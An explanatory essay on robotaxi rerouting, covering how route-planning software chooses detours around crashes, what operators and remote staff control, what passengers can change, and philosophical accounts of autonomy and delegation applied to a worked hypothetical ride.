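# Delegating self-governance to automated systems: the robotaxi that reroutes around an accident

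## What happens when a robotaxi reroutes around an accident

A robotaxi is a driverless car in a company's fleet that carries paying passengers. The passenger enters a destination in an app, and the car drives her there. If a crash blocks a street on the planned route, the software reroutes the car by choosing another way to the same destination, normally without asking her.

A reroute is a small event, and most passengers probably give it little thought. But adults ordinarily decide for themselves how to get across town, and philosophers have long been interested in self-governance, which means directing one's conduct by one's own ends, plans and reasons. A passenger whose car reroutes has let somebody or something else make one such decision. This raises the questions of what she has handed over, to whom and on what terms, and whether her position differs from that of someone who follows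 a map or takes a lift to the fifth floor. Much of the answer depends on how the cars, and the companies behind them, work.

### Where the cars run

*Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, points out that companies have so far deployed automated cars (cars that drive without moment-to-moment human control) only in fleets. A passenger therefore always deals with an operator, the company that runs the service and decides how its vehicles behave.

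Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States. It served 14 cities at the start of September, when it began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas came next (Waymo, *Announcements*), and on 20 October Herger (2026) put the total at 15 metropolitan areas in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area are among the older ones. In Austin, riders book a Waymo through Uber. The fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to the news site Semafor (cited in Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The best ride figures come from California, where operators must report to the state. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about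 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Regulators decide where an operator may charge a fare. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) approved a Waymo request effective 14 August, and Electrek (2026) reported that the approval covers paid driverless rides in 18 counties. Amazon-owned Zoox builds a car with no steering wheel. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reported that federal regulators cleared Zoox at the end of July to charge for rides once it had state and local approval. Zoox began paid rides in Las Vegas in August, while its San Francisco rides were still free, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Tesla has run a driverless service in Austin since June 2025. Its Bay Area "Robotaxi" had a human in the driver's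 seat when Electrek compared the companies in August, so it was not a robotaxi in the sense used here.

### How the software finds another way

A route planner works on a stripped-down copy of the street map. Junctions become points, and each stretch of road between two junctions becomes a link with a number attached, its cost. Expected driving time usually makes up most of the cost. The designers can add a penalty for anything they want the car to avoid, and they can give turns links of their own, so that a left turn costs more than a right turn at the same junction. The cost of a whole route is then a plain sum:

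cost of route = total expected minutes + total penalties

The planner looks for the route with the lowest total. A city has too many possible routes to compare one by one, so the textbook method, published by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1959, searches outward from the car's position. It gives each neighbouring junction a provisional total, picks the junction with the lowest one, and treats that total as final. This is safe because no link has a negative value, so any other way to that junction would have a total at least as high. The search then continues from that junction to its neighbours. Whenever it finds a route to a junction with a lower total, it records the new total and the junction it came through. Once the destination's total is final, the software follows these records backwards to get the route. Commercial planners tend to use faster variants, such as ones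 that explore the roads leading towards the destination first. If built properly, they find a route with the same total.

Waymo describes its planning only in outline. According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, the car uses a detailed 3D map to locate itself and decide its route "all on its own". Waymo's *Routing* page for riders lists construction zones, traffic and "territory boundaries" (the edges of the area where the company offers rides) among the factors that affect the route. Waymo also warns riders that the best route for one of its cars may differ from the one a human driver would take, for example to avoid a busy intersection. It doesn't tell riders how much weight each factor carries, such as how many minutes the software would add to a trip to avoid that intersection.

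The planner can receive information about a crash from several sources. The car's own sensors may detect a blocked lane or a line of stopped traffic. Another car in the fleet may have already encountered the crash. Waymo said in 2019 that a car that detects a collision ahead can reroute and alert the operations center to help other vehicles. Traffic data may show a street slowing down before any robotaxi comes near it, and police or a road authority may report a closure.

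The software then removes the road segment from its map if the closure is complete, or adds the expected delay to the segment's travel time if it is partial. The estimated delay is often rough, since a camera can show that a lane is blocked but not when the tow truck will come. The software searches again for the fastest route from the car's current position, and if the route has changed, the driving software follows the new one street by street. Sometimes the car can't follow the planned route, and the software has to search again. Waymo's cars, for example, also reroute when they miss a turn or when traffic keeps them out of the turn lane.

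### One ride in numbers

In a hypothetical ride, a woman books a robotaxi across town. Just after the car pulls away, a crash on the planned route raises the remaining time from 12 minutes to 27. There are two ways around it. Route A takes 17 minutes. Route B takes 15, but it includes two difficult left turns, and the operator's formula adds 1.5 minutes for each, giving B a score of 18. The software compares 27, 17 and 18, and the car takes route A.

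The passenger would have taken B. She has a reason to avoid route A that nobody at the company knows about; perhaps it runs past a building she would rather not see. She would accept five extra minutes of travel to avoid A, so A is equivalent to a 22-minute trip for her, compared with 15 minutes for B.

| Route | Driving time | Charge for left turns | Cost in the operator's formula | Her private cost | Cost to her |
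|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route, with the crash | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Route A | 17 | 0 | **17** | 5 | 22 |
| Route B | 15 | 3 | 18 | 0 | **15** |

*All figures in minutes. The lowest cost in each of the two cost columns is in bold.*

She would prefer B even if she counted left turns at the operator's rate, because B would come to 18 minutes, four fewer than A. A would be the better route for her only if she counted each turn as more than 3.5 minutes.

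The operator's result is much more sensitive to its inputs. B's total is 15 minutes plus two turn penalties, so any penalty below one minute a turn would have sent the car down B. If the software had expected the crash to add less than five minutes, the car would have stayed on the planned route. The software found the route with the lowest total given the figures in its map, so none of this means it made a mistake, but those figures did not include her five minutes.

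Waymo bases the fare on the most direct route and does not change it if the car goes another way. The same rule applies to the invented ride.

### What kind of decision a route is

The traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels of control. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) use his scheme in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* to ask what automated cars take over from people. Operational decisions concern the controls, such as pressing a pedal or turning the wheel. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres such as overtaking, turning or stopping. Strategic decisions concern planning the trip and include, in Michon's words, "the determination of trip, goal, route and vehicle choice".

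Under this scheme, choosing between routes A and B is a strategic decision, like choosing the destination and choosing to take a robotaxi. The passenger made those two choices herself, but the software chooses the route and makes every decision on the two lower levels. In a Zoox, she could not drive the car herself even if the company allowed it, because it has no steering wheel.

Rerouting fits the scheme a little awkwardly, though, because Michon placed strategic decisions at the planning stage, and a reroute happens in the middle of traffic, sometimes for a purely tactical reason like a missed turn. Santoni de Sio and Fossa seem to see it both ways. Early in their chapter, they group choosing a route with swerving and speeding, as one more driving decision. Later, following Michon, they put it on the strategic level, which they connect with a person's freedom to pursue a good life through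 mobility. Both views have some merit. If A and B differ only by a minute or two, choosing between them is much like choosing a lane. For the woman in the invented ride, it is also a choice about where she is willing to go, and the software cannot distinguish her case from the ordinary one.

### Who can change the route

The software searches for a route, but the operator has already set the map, the penalties, the service area and, in some cities, which riders may use the freeway. According to Waymo's *Freeway routes* page, freeway trips are available in Miami, Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, but only to some riders, as the company gradually extends access. Two people who book the same trip at the same moment may therefore get different routes because Waymo has given only one of them freeway access.

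Police and road authorities can close a street or direct traffic down another, and officials can order robotaxis out of a whole area. Officers occasionally intervene more directly. At the start of March 2026, a policeman in Austin got into a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance and drove it away, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026).

A vehicle can also get help from remote staff, who respond to its requests or suggest a path when its software is unsure. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares them to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, and says a truck might need them when it meets an unusual road closure. Waymo's staff respond to requests from cars rather than watching over them. Their tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around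 an obstacle. The car's software can reject the suggestion, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before anyone answers. Specially trained Waymo staff also have a tool that could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used it outside training. Zoox's staff can also suggest a path, and the car's software determines whether and how to follow it.

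Tesla's staff can do much more. Tesla says they can change the vehicle's path, waypoints or destination and, as a last resort, drive the car themselves at no more than 10 mph. Changing the destination overrides the one strategic choice the passenger made in the app, and none of the other six companies reports that its staff can do this.

Only Waymo published a staff count. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 people on duty worldwide at any given time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one person for every 43 vehicles, and about 34 rides an hour per person. Roughly half of the staff are in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet has grown by about a third since then, so the ratio may have changed. Tesla gave the locations of its two centres, Austin and Palo Alto, but no staff count, and Zoox said only that it has several centres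 in the United States.

All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report also questions whether the cars reliably reject bad advice, citing a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. A reroute like the one in the invented example probably involves no human. The software would have no reason to request help in choosing between two open streets that differ by one minute, and with 34 rides an hour each, the staff would hardly have time to choose routes as well.

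### What the passenger can do

That leaves the passenger herself. During a Waymo ride she has these means of affecting where the car goes:

- **Change the destination.** She can do this in the app at any point in the trip, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, and the app shows her the new price.
- **Add a stop.** Waymo allows up to four on a trip and charges a small fee for them.
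- **Ask the car to pull over.** This ends the ride early. The car looks for a safe place to stop, and she can cancel the request before it gets there. At the dropoff point she can also have the car pull ahead to another spot nearby.
- **Call Support.** A button on the screen or in the app connects her to a member of staff.

She also starts the ride with a tap and can adjust the temperature, the music and her seat. All other controls are off-limits, according to Waymo's *In-car features* page, and the company's rules forbid riders from sitting in the driver's seat or touching the wheel or pedals.

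None of these controls lets her choose the route. Before she books, she can look at the planned route, as Waymo recommends to people who care about freeways, and decline the ride if she dislikes it. After that, the screen only displays the route. Some of Waymo's newest cars have a voice assistant, Gemini, which can pass on a request to pull over but otherwise has no control over movement or routing, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). In an ordinary taxi, she could have asked the driver to avoid a street without giving a reason. Motor1 notes that a robotaxi rider, with no driver to ask for a quick change of route, has to go through the app or the support line.

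The woman in the hypothetical ride could get around this, clumsily, by adding a stop on route B, which would make the software plan a route through that point. She would need to notice that the car was heading for route A, think of an address on B, and enter it before the two routes split. The car would pull over at that address, and she would pay for the stop, although a reroute that the software makes on its own is free.

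A Tesla rider might have another option. Tesla says that riders can ask for help and speak to its remote staff, who can change waypoints. The company does not say whether staff would do this because a passenger dislikes a street.

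## What self-governance is, and which part of it a route choice exercises

A robotaxi passenger can change her destination, add a stop or end the ride, but she cannot choose the route. Whether this reduces her self-governance depends on what self-governance is, which philosophers disagree about. Their theories, most of which use the word "autonomy", imply different answers for the same ride.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as governing oneself, which means acting on considerations and desires that belong to one's authentic self and that nobody has simply imposed. It distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether a person's wants are her own, from freedom, which concerns whether anything stops her from acting on them. A passenger trapped behind a jammed car door is not free to get out, but her wish to get out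 is still her own.

A person can also govern most of her life while lacking control over one part of it. The encyclopedia's example is the addicted smoker. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter of a 2021 book by Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, describes a woman, Ali, who lives much as she pleases but whose employer keeps giving her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others. Ali lacks local autonomy at work but has global autonomy, or autonomy over her life as a whole. Another woman, Bari, has local autonomy but lacks global autonomy. Her family and community fix her duties, such as cooking, caring for relatives and obeying her husband, but leave her plenty of freedom in how she carries them out. A rerouted passenger is, at worst, in Ali's position. One unwanted street doesn't take away her control over her life as a whole, so the question is how much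 local self-governance she loses and whether that loss matters.

### Kant's law-giving will and the "autonomous" car

"Autonomy" has an older and more demanding sense than the one applied to cars. In 1785 Immanuel Kant defined it as the property the will has of being a law to itself. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) distinguishes a negative and a positive side. On the negative side, no desire, custom, ruler or god gives a rational agent a reason to act unless she takes it as one. On the positive side, reason itself supplies principles that bind her, and these hold for everyone because every rational agent has reason. Kant's test for them, the categorical imperative, is to act only on a principle that you could will as a universal law. In one of his examples, someone short of money considers borrowing on a false promise and asks what would happen if everybody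 in difficulty did the same. Nobody would believe such promises, so the principle could not be a universal law. She therefore rules it out, following a law that her own reason made.

Choosing a street rarely calls on this capacity. Either route is normally morally permissible, so the traveller can pick. Philosophers therefore distinguish moral autonomy, Kant's subject, from personal autonomy, which a person can exercise over any part of her life, including her route across town.

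The car has neither kind. Kant's autonomy requires, among other things, the ability to examine any proposed reason and reject it. The route planner in the hypothetical ride adds 1.5 minutes for each difficult left turn because the operator chose that figure, and it can't evaluate whether 1.5 is too much. If the operator lowered the figure to 0.9, the car would take route B, but it would be strange to say the car had changed its mind. Companies now train much of their driving software on data instead of writing out every rule, but people still choose the training objectives.

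In 1788 Kant argued that if people were free simply because the causes of their actions lie inside them, their freedom would be that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, quotes the passage and asks how "autonomy", Kant's word for what is essentially human, came to describe vehicles.

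Both "autonomy" and "automation" begin with the Greek *autos*, "self", to which "autonomy" adds *nomos*, "law". "Automation" goes back to a verb that the standard Greek dictionary translates as acting of one's own accord, or "offhand or unadvisedly", and the Greeks had a goddess of chance named Automatia. Chiodo argues that people have swapped the two ideas, crediting machines with autonomy and behaving like automata, because they can then blame the machines for the decisions. Her example is a search engine that listed her at the wrong university. Google repeatedly rejected her correction in automatic replies, and she solved the problem only by asking a person at a former publisher to update the old web page the algorithm had taken the information from.

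The etymology only partly describes robotaxis. "By chance" doesn't fit, because a route planner with the same map and the same weights will find the same lowest total every time. "Of itself" fits better, as it does for the turnspit. Chiodo's point about blame doesn't depend on the etymology, though it applies to operators more than to passengers. Anyone at the company who explains a detour by saying that the car chose it leaves out who set the weight for left turns.

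The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) proposes "independent" as an alternative to "autonomous". It argues that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will. In its account, humans have these because they can reflect, create ethical principles and answer for their actions, while robots and AI systems lack them because programming and external inputs determine what they do. A self-driving car obeys traffic rules without weighing their moral importance, so on this view it is independent at most.

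The third premise is the weak one. Many philosophers think that people can be responsible for what they do even if genes, upbringing and surroundings determine it. If they are right, the car isn't disqualified merely because outside causes determine what it does. The second premise gives a better reason, which is that a route planner can't reflect on its principles and revise them as a person can. "Independent" is also an awkward label for a robotaxi. The university explains it as freedom from external control, but a robotaxi relies on its operator's map and penalties, and remote staff may help in situations its software can't confidently handle. "Automated" is a more modest term, meaning only that nobody is controlling the car from moment to moment. Chiodo notes that European bodies, including the EU's expert group on driverless mobility, seem to prefer it.

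### Acting on desires and plans of one's own

Many modern theories of personal autonomy start from people who do what they want and still don't seem to govern themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* traces part of autonomy's appeal to the wish not to be at war with oneself. Harry Frankfurt's best-known example of this conflict, from 1971, is a drug addict who hates the addiction. The addict has a first-order desire for the drug and also second-order desires, which are desires about desires. One of these, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition, is for the desire to stay clean to be the one that leads to action. When the addict gives in to the craving, the addict acts on a desire but against this volition. On Frankfurt's account, a person governs herself when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to move her.

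Gerald Dworkin's account in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) is close to Frankfurt's. He held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and has come to do so in the right way. Approval that results from manipulation doesn't count, since a cult could train a recruit to approve of every desire it had planted in him.

On these accounts, the reroute doesn't affect the passenger's self-governance. The woman in the hypothetical ride wants to cross town and is content to have that desire. The reroute doesn't give her a new desire or get her to act on one she rejects. Her wish to avoid route A is still her own, even though it isn't met. Frankfurt and Dworkin would worry more about a passenger who books robotaxis out of habit but wishes she were the kind of person who walked.

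The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two standard objections. The first is that "identify" is ambiguous. If it means recognising a desire as part of oneself, an addict can identify with a craving. If it means approving of the desire, people lack autonomy whenever they act on a trait they would rather not have, which seems too strict, since many of people's faults are authentically their own. The second objection is a regress. If a first-order desire must be endorsed by a second-order one, the second-order desire must be endorsed too, and so on. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts the replies into two groups. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman rely on how a person's attitudes fit together, while Dworkin and John Christman rely on how she came to have them.

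For Bratman, the attitudes that matter most are plans. He thinks a second-order desire is only one more desire, with no special right to count as the person's own point of view. Plans have a better claim because they tie her conduct together over time, so what she decides on Monday shapes what she does on Friday. Some plans are policies for recurring situations, such as never lending money to relatives. Some policies settle which considerations she will treat as reasons. A person governs herself when policies of this kind guide her thought and action and she isn't in conflict with herself about them.

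The reroute looks different on this theory, because plans are normally incomplete. Someone who plans to visit a friend on Saturday can work out how to get there later. When the passenger books her ride, her plan includes a destination but no route. If she has no views about the streets, the software fills a gap she was happy to leave open. It also rescues her plan, since the car would otherwise need another 27 minutes. But if she has a policy of keeping away from a certain building, the new route breaks it. She still holds the policy and will presumably follow it the next time she decides something for herself, but it has no influence on where she goes for one stretch of road.

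### Options, and the power of other people

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life and sets three conditions for autonomy. She needs the mental abilities to form intentions and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrates the condition about options with two invented characters. A man in a pit has enough food but can choose only such things as when to eat and when to sleep. A woman on an island spends all her time escaping a dangerous beast. Raz counts neither as autonomous, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman's are all about survival.

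Compared with the man in the pit, a passenger who can't choose between two streets has lost very little. She had more substantial options before she booked: a bus, a bicycle, another company's car, or staying at home. Automated planning may even add to her options. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, applies the philosopher John Danaher's version of Raz's conditions to automated route planning. He points out that people can use it to reach places they have never been, without worrying about a wrong turn. It can also help them choose the right means to their ends, since it has far more information about jams and closures than they do. Without it, the passenger in the hypothetical ride might well have learned of the crash only once she was stuck behind it.

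Independence is the more doubtful condition. The operator hasn't threatened or deceived her, but its penalty for left turns determined the route. If a company secretly sent cars past shops that paid for the exposure, a possibility Fossa also discusses, riders could clearly complain that their independence had been violated. A penalty that applies to every car and is meant to avoid awkward junctions is much harder to describe as manipulation.

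Theories like Frankfurt's consider only what goes on inside a person's head. Oshana (1998) argued in *Personal Autonomy and Society* that a person's relations with other people are also essential to self-governance. One of her examples, as *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* retells it, is a wife who has chosen to be the "angel of the house". She has thought about her subservience, approves of it and enjoys it, but she has no say in the family's important decisions and none of the skills or connections she would need to leave. She is self-governing by Frankfurt's test, but not by Oshana's, because somebody else has power over her life. The reverse case is a successful professional with money of her own who wishes she could live like the angel of the house. Her life conflicts with her deepest values, but Oshana holds that she governs herself.

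Under Oshana's test, autonomy depends on what other people could do, whether or not they do it. A person isn't autonomous if her social relations "would enfeeble her ability to determine how she will live" if others wanted that. If the car's software had given left turns a smaller penalty, the car would have taken route B, and the passenger would have had her preferred street but no more control over the route. Still, power over one trip is much less than power over how she lives, since she can get out and needn't book again. An operator would have more power over a blind woman in a suburb with one robotaxi company and no buses, who might have to arrange her work and friendships around where its cars go.

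The same chapter uses New York's stop-and-frisk policy to explain how small impositions can add up. Police made over 4.4 million street stops from 2004 through 2012. Each stop was usually short, but together they exposed residents, especially Black and Hispanic residents, to arbitrary power in their daily lives. Residents couldn't avoid being on the street, but most passengers can decline a ride, so reroutes would come to resemble the stops only for people who had no other way to travel.

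Oshana's critics object that she builds a view of the good life into the definition of self-governance, so that someone who freely joins a strict religious order no longer counts as self-governing. Andrea Westlund's relational theory avoids this by allowing commitments of any content, provided the person is ready to answer for them when somebody raises a serious question. A deferential wife fails this test if, when someone asks why she defers, she can only refer the questioner to her husband. A passenger passes easily if, when a friend asks why she is letting the car go down that street, she can reply that she doesn't mind as long as she arrives by nine. If she does mind, she would have to say that nobody asked her about the route.

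Relational theories don't treat every decision by somebody else as a loss of self-governance. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* argues that a person can share authority over her own choices with others, and must be able to.

### Four things a traveller may govern

A traveller can decide whether to go, where to go, which route to take, and how to handle the vehicle. Michon's strategic level covers the first three decisions, and his two lower levels cover the last. People regularly give up some of these decisions and keep the others.

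| Way of travelling | Whether to go | Where to | By which way | How to handle the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own car | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller |
| Taxi with a driver | Traveller | Traveller | Driver, unless she asks for a route | Driver |
| Bus | Traveller | Traveller, among the stops | Bus company | Driver |
| Robotaxi | Traveller | Traveller, within the service area | Software, under the operator's settings | Software, under the operator's settings |

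*Who decides what, in an ordinary trip.*

Few people think bus passengers lack self-governance, although they have even less influence over the route than taxi passengers do. But a bus normally keeps to its line, so a passenger who checks the map before boarding has chosen the streets along with the bus. A robotaxi passenger sees a planned route that the car may change at any moment. She has accepted a method of choosing streets without knowing which streets it will select.

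Rerouting belongs in the "By which way" column, since the passenger has already decided to go and the destination stays the same, but it can also affect the other columns. The trip was due to take 12 minutes when the car set off, and after the crash it needed 17 on the route the car chose. A passenger who knew that beforehand might have taken her bicycle, though the crash caused most of the delay, since even route B takes 15. For someone avoiding a building, going past it is also part of where the trip takes her. Less obviously, handling can determine the choice of streets, because the operator's formula counts route B's two difficult left turns against it. A woman driving her own car who was comfortable with left turns would have no reason to count them.

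### Whether a choice of street matters enough

Choosing a street may be an exercise of self-governance and still be too minor to deserve much protection. Rubel, Castro and Pham come close to this view in a remark about digital maps in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, another chapter of their book. The chapter covers when people have a claim to information about automated systems that affect them. One of its main cases is Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who lost a job at the Red Cross after a background check confused her with an Illinois woman of the same name who faced a drug charge.

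They propose that a person has a claim to information about such a system on four conditions. The information must help her act on her values, and it must do so because the system has restricted her ability to act on them. The system must greatly affect significant parts of her life, and the information must allow her to correct or reduce those effects. Taylor meets all four conditions, since she could have used an explanation of the mix-up to challenge the report.

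In their chapter, Rubel and colleagues argue that people who follow a map app don't meet these conditions. They think it's a close call whether even insurance rates and air fares affect significant enough parts of a person's life. The routes that Google Maps suggests, they write, "do not impose restrictions on one's practical agency", their term for the ability to act effectively on one's values. They base this claim on a comparison with having no automated system, which is the baseline they prefer. An app that occasionally picks a poor route still leaves people better able to get around than they would be with no app.

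Fossa questions both the claim about significance and the claim about restriction. He argues that people have many personal reasons for preferring one road to another, and that some of these have moral weight. A traveller may want to avoid a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, or a stretch of road where sensors would collect data about her without her consent. He also points out that a driver can ignore a map app, while an automated car both works out the route and drives it.

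The two sides are partly discussing different situations. Rubel and colleagues were writing about suggestions to people who steer for themselves, so their remark doesn't cover a car that follows its own suggestion. Fossa assumes that passengers own the car, and grants that shared vehicles would need a separate discussion. A robotaxi passenger doesn't give up steering, since she wouldn't have steered an ordinary taxi either, but in an ordinary taxi she could have talked to the driver.

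The choice of baseline also matters. For the woman in the hypothetical ride, route A counts as 22 minutes, including the five that stand for her private reason. Staying on the blocked route would have counted as 27, so she is five minutes better off than with no reroute. But she is seven minutes worse off than if she had chosen for herself, because she would have taken route B at 15. "No automated system" is a hard baseline to apply here, because without the software there is no robotaxi. The software has restricted her if the alternative is a human driver who would have taken B at her request, but probably not if the alternative is walking.

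Suppose three passengers make this trip, and the car takes each down route A. The first doesn't care which way it goes. She answers messages and doesn't notice that route B would have been two minutes faster. Rubel and colleagues' remark fits her well, because the route doesn't conflict with any of her ends, plans or values. Fossa would agree that she has gained something, since he counts the time and attention that automation frees as support for a person's autonomy. A screen asking her to choose between A and B would use up a little of that time and attention.

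The second passenger is avoiding a building on route A, and how much this matters depends on her reason. If she just finds the building ugly, the reroute is about as serious as the car playing a song she dislikes. If a man who used to beat her lives there, keeping away from it may be one of the more important decisions she has made. She might accept the same five extra minutes in either case, so the length of the detour doesn't show how much avoiding the building matters to her. Fossa is right that a route can matter to someone avoiding a violent former partner. Rubel and colleagues could accept this and keep their principle, which concerns a system's effect on a particular person's life, but they would have to treat their remark about maps as a generalisation with exceptions.

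The third passenger is hurrying to a hospital where her father is dying. A great deal depends on her route, but she has little interest in choosing it herself. She wants the fastest one and would gladly let software with better information find it. She would object to the formula, which added two minutes to her trip to avoid two left turns. A choice can therefore be "significant" because much depends on the result, or because it expresses something the traveller has decided about her own life. An operator could satisfy the hospital passenger completely by removing the penalty for left turns. That change would help the woman with the violent former partner only by luck, because the formula would still not include her reason.

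The same person may have different priorities on different days. Fossa's example is a passenger who prefers to avoid a neighbourhood she thinks unsafe, but not when she has to get to a hospital in an emergency. The hypothetical ride can illustrate this if the building stands on route B instead of route A. On an ordinary day, B then counts as 20 minutes for the woman and A as 17, so she would take A. On the way to the hospital she no longer cares about the building, so B counts as 15 minutes and she would take B. An app setting that always avoided the building would give her the route she wants on the ordinary day but not in the emergency.

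## What it is to delegate a decision

The passenger in the hypothetical ride chose her destination, and the software chose route A. Whether she delegated the choice of route depends on what delegating a decision involves. It seems natural to say that she did, but people use "delegate" loosely, for anything from handing a project to a junior colleague to leaving the dishes to a dishwasher.

A simple case is a woman who asks her brother to pick the restaurant for her birthday dinner. It has five features that might belong in a definition:

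1. Ownership: where she has her dinner is hers to decide.
2. Discretion: her brother may choose among restaurants without asking her.
3. Benefit: he is supposed to choose on her behalf.
4. Revocability: she can change her mind and pick the restaurant herself.
5. Answerability: if he chooses badly, her guests can fairly ask why she left it to him.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI agents may access, explains that delegation in contract law is the transfer of contractual duties from one party to another, as when a builder has an electrician do the wiring. The passenger has no duty to drive across town, so if she delegates anything, it is a power to decide.

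### Whether the decision is hers to give

A man who tells his bus driver to take whichever route she likes has not delegated the decision, because it was never his to make. His permission doesn't change what she is allowed to do.

On one theory, though, he has delegated something just by counting on the bus. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone set it out in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), and later computer scientists have built on it. They hold that a person delegates whenever she needs or wants somebody else's action and includes it in her own plan. In weak delegation, she takes advantage of something the other person will do anyway. In mild delegation, she prompts the action without any agreement. In strict (or strong) delegation, the two agree on the task, and the delegate knows that she is relying on him.

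Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), in *Delegation and mental states*, restate the theory in formal logic and call weak delegation "passive". The slides for a talk of the same title give the example of Gabriela, who expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom. The delegation is weak if she simply waits, mild if she mentions that her parents are coming, and strict if the flatmate agrees to clean. Lorini and colleagues also prove, within their logic, that someone who delegates passively does not intend the result. They count a result as intended only if the person believes it won't come about without her.

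Weak delegation is what most people would call reliance. Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, acknowledges that this notion is broader than the one organisations use, in which the delegator also gives the other person a power and some of the responsibility. Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, argue that delegation requires not only reliance but also the authority to permit the action. Someone can delegate a car repair to a mechanic because he owns the car, and his request gives the mechanic permission to work on it.

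Longin and Nguyen add that the action must have been forbidden to the delegate beforehand. This seems too strict for decisions. Nobody forbade the brother to have a favourite restaurant or to tell the family about it. Because of his sister's request, his choice now settles where she will eat.

Thomas Hobbes had a similar idea in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He called someone who speaks or acts for another person an actor, and the person who owns those words and actions the author. An actor has authority when he acts by commission or licence "from him whose right it is". If he only pretends to have it, his agreements bind nobody but himself. Hobbes also considered guardians, who act for children and for people who have lost their reason. These people are not authors of what a guardian does unless they later gain or regain the use of reason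 and judge it reasonable. A guardian may therefore make somebody else's decisions for that person's good without delegation, which requires the owner of a decision to hand it over.

Some decisions and acts are so personal that no one can delegate them. If a student sends a friend to sit her exam, the student has not sat it.

### How much the delegate may decide

A woman can ask a friend to drive her to the station, or she can tell him to take Mill Street, turn left at the church and stop at the station. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi call the first request open delegation, because it specifies only a result, and the second closed delegation, because it specifies the steps. Most requests fall between the two. Even a driver with a fixed route must decide when to brake, and they think that delegating an action always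 leaves a little for the delegate to decide.

To delegate a particular decision, the woman has to leave that decision open to the delegate, and giving him discretion over other things isn't enough. A friend who must take Mill Street can still choose lanes and gaps in the traffic, but he can't choose the route. She has delegated the driving to him and kept the choice of route for herself.

She may leave it open because she doesn't care, can't drive or doesn't know the town. Another reason, which Falcone and Castelfranchi emphasise, is that nobody can specify every step of a plan in a world that keeps changing. Some steps require up-to-date local knowledge that only the delegate will have, for example about a crash that happens after the car has pulled away.

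Taking advice can look like delegating a decision, but the traveller still has to adopt the recommendation, even if the adviser has considered every street in the city. A simple test is to ask what happens if she does nothing. If a driver ignores a friend's suggested detour, the car stays on its route, but if a robotaxi passenger ignores her screen, the car takes her down route A.

### Acting on someone's behalf

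Suppose the host of a party lets a guest choose the music. It is the host's party, the guest has a free choice, the host can take the choice back, and the other guests know whom to blame. But the guest may play whatever he likes, so the host has given him a treat and delegated nothing. If she had asked him to find something that would get her friends dancing, she would have delegated the choice. The other four conditions hold in both versions, so the benefit condition is not redundant.

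It is also central to the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and lawyers. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a widely used summary of the American rules, agency arises when two people agree that one (the agent) will act on behalf of the other (the principal) and under her control. The agent must act loyally for her benefit in everything connected with the relationship, stay within his authority, and follow her lawful instructions.

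A borrower may give a lender the power to sell her property if she stops paying. The lender holds that power for his own protection, and the American Law Institute distinguishes this "power given as security" from an agent's authority. The borrower normally can't revoke it, because a power she could cancel at will wouldn't protect the lender.

The benefit condition concerns the terms on which the delegate receives the power, and he can break those terms and still be the delegate. An estate agent who secretly takes money from the buyer is still the seller's agent, which is why taking the money is a betrayal. Sitkoff (2013), writing about the law of trustees and other fiduciaries, describes the basic worry as an agent favouring his own interests when they differ from the principal's. This worry would not arise if disloyal agents stopped being agents.

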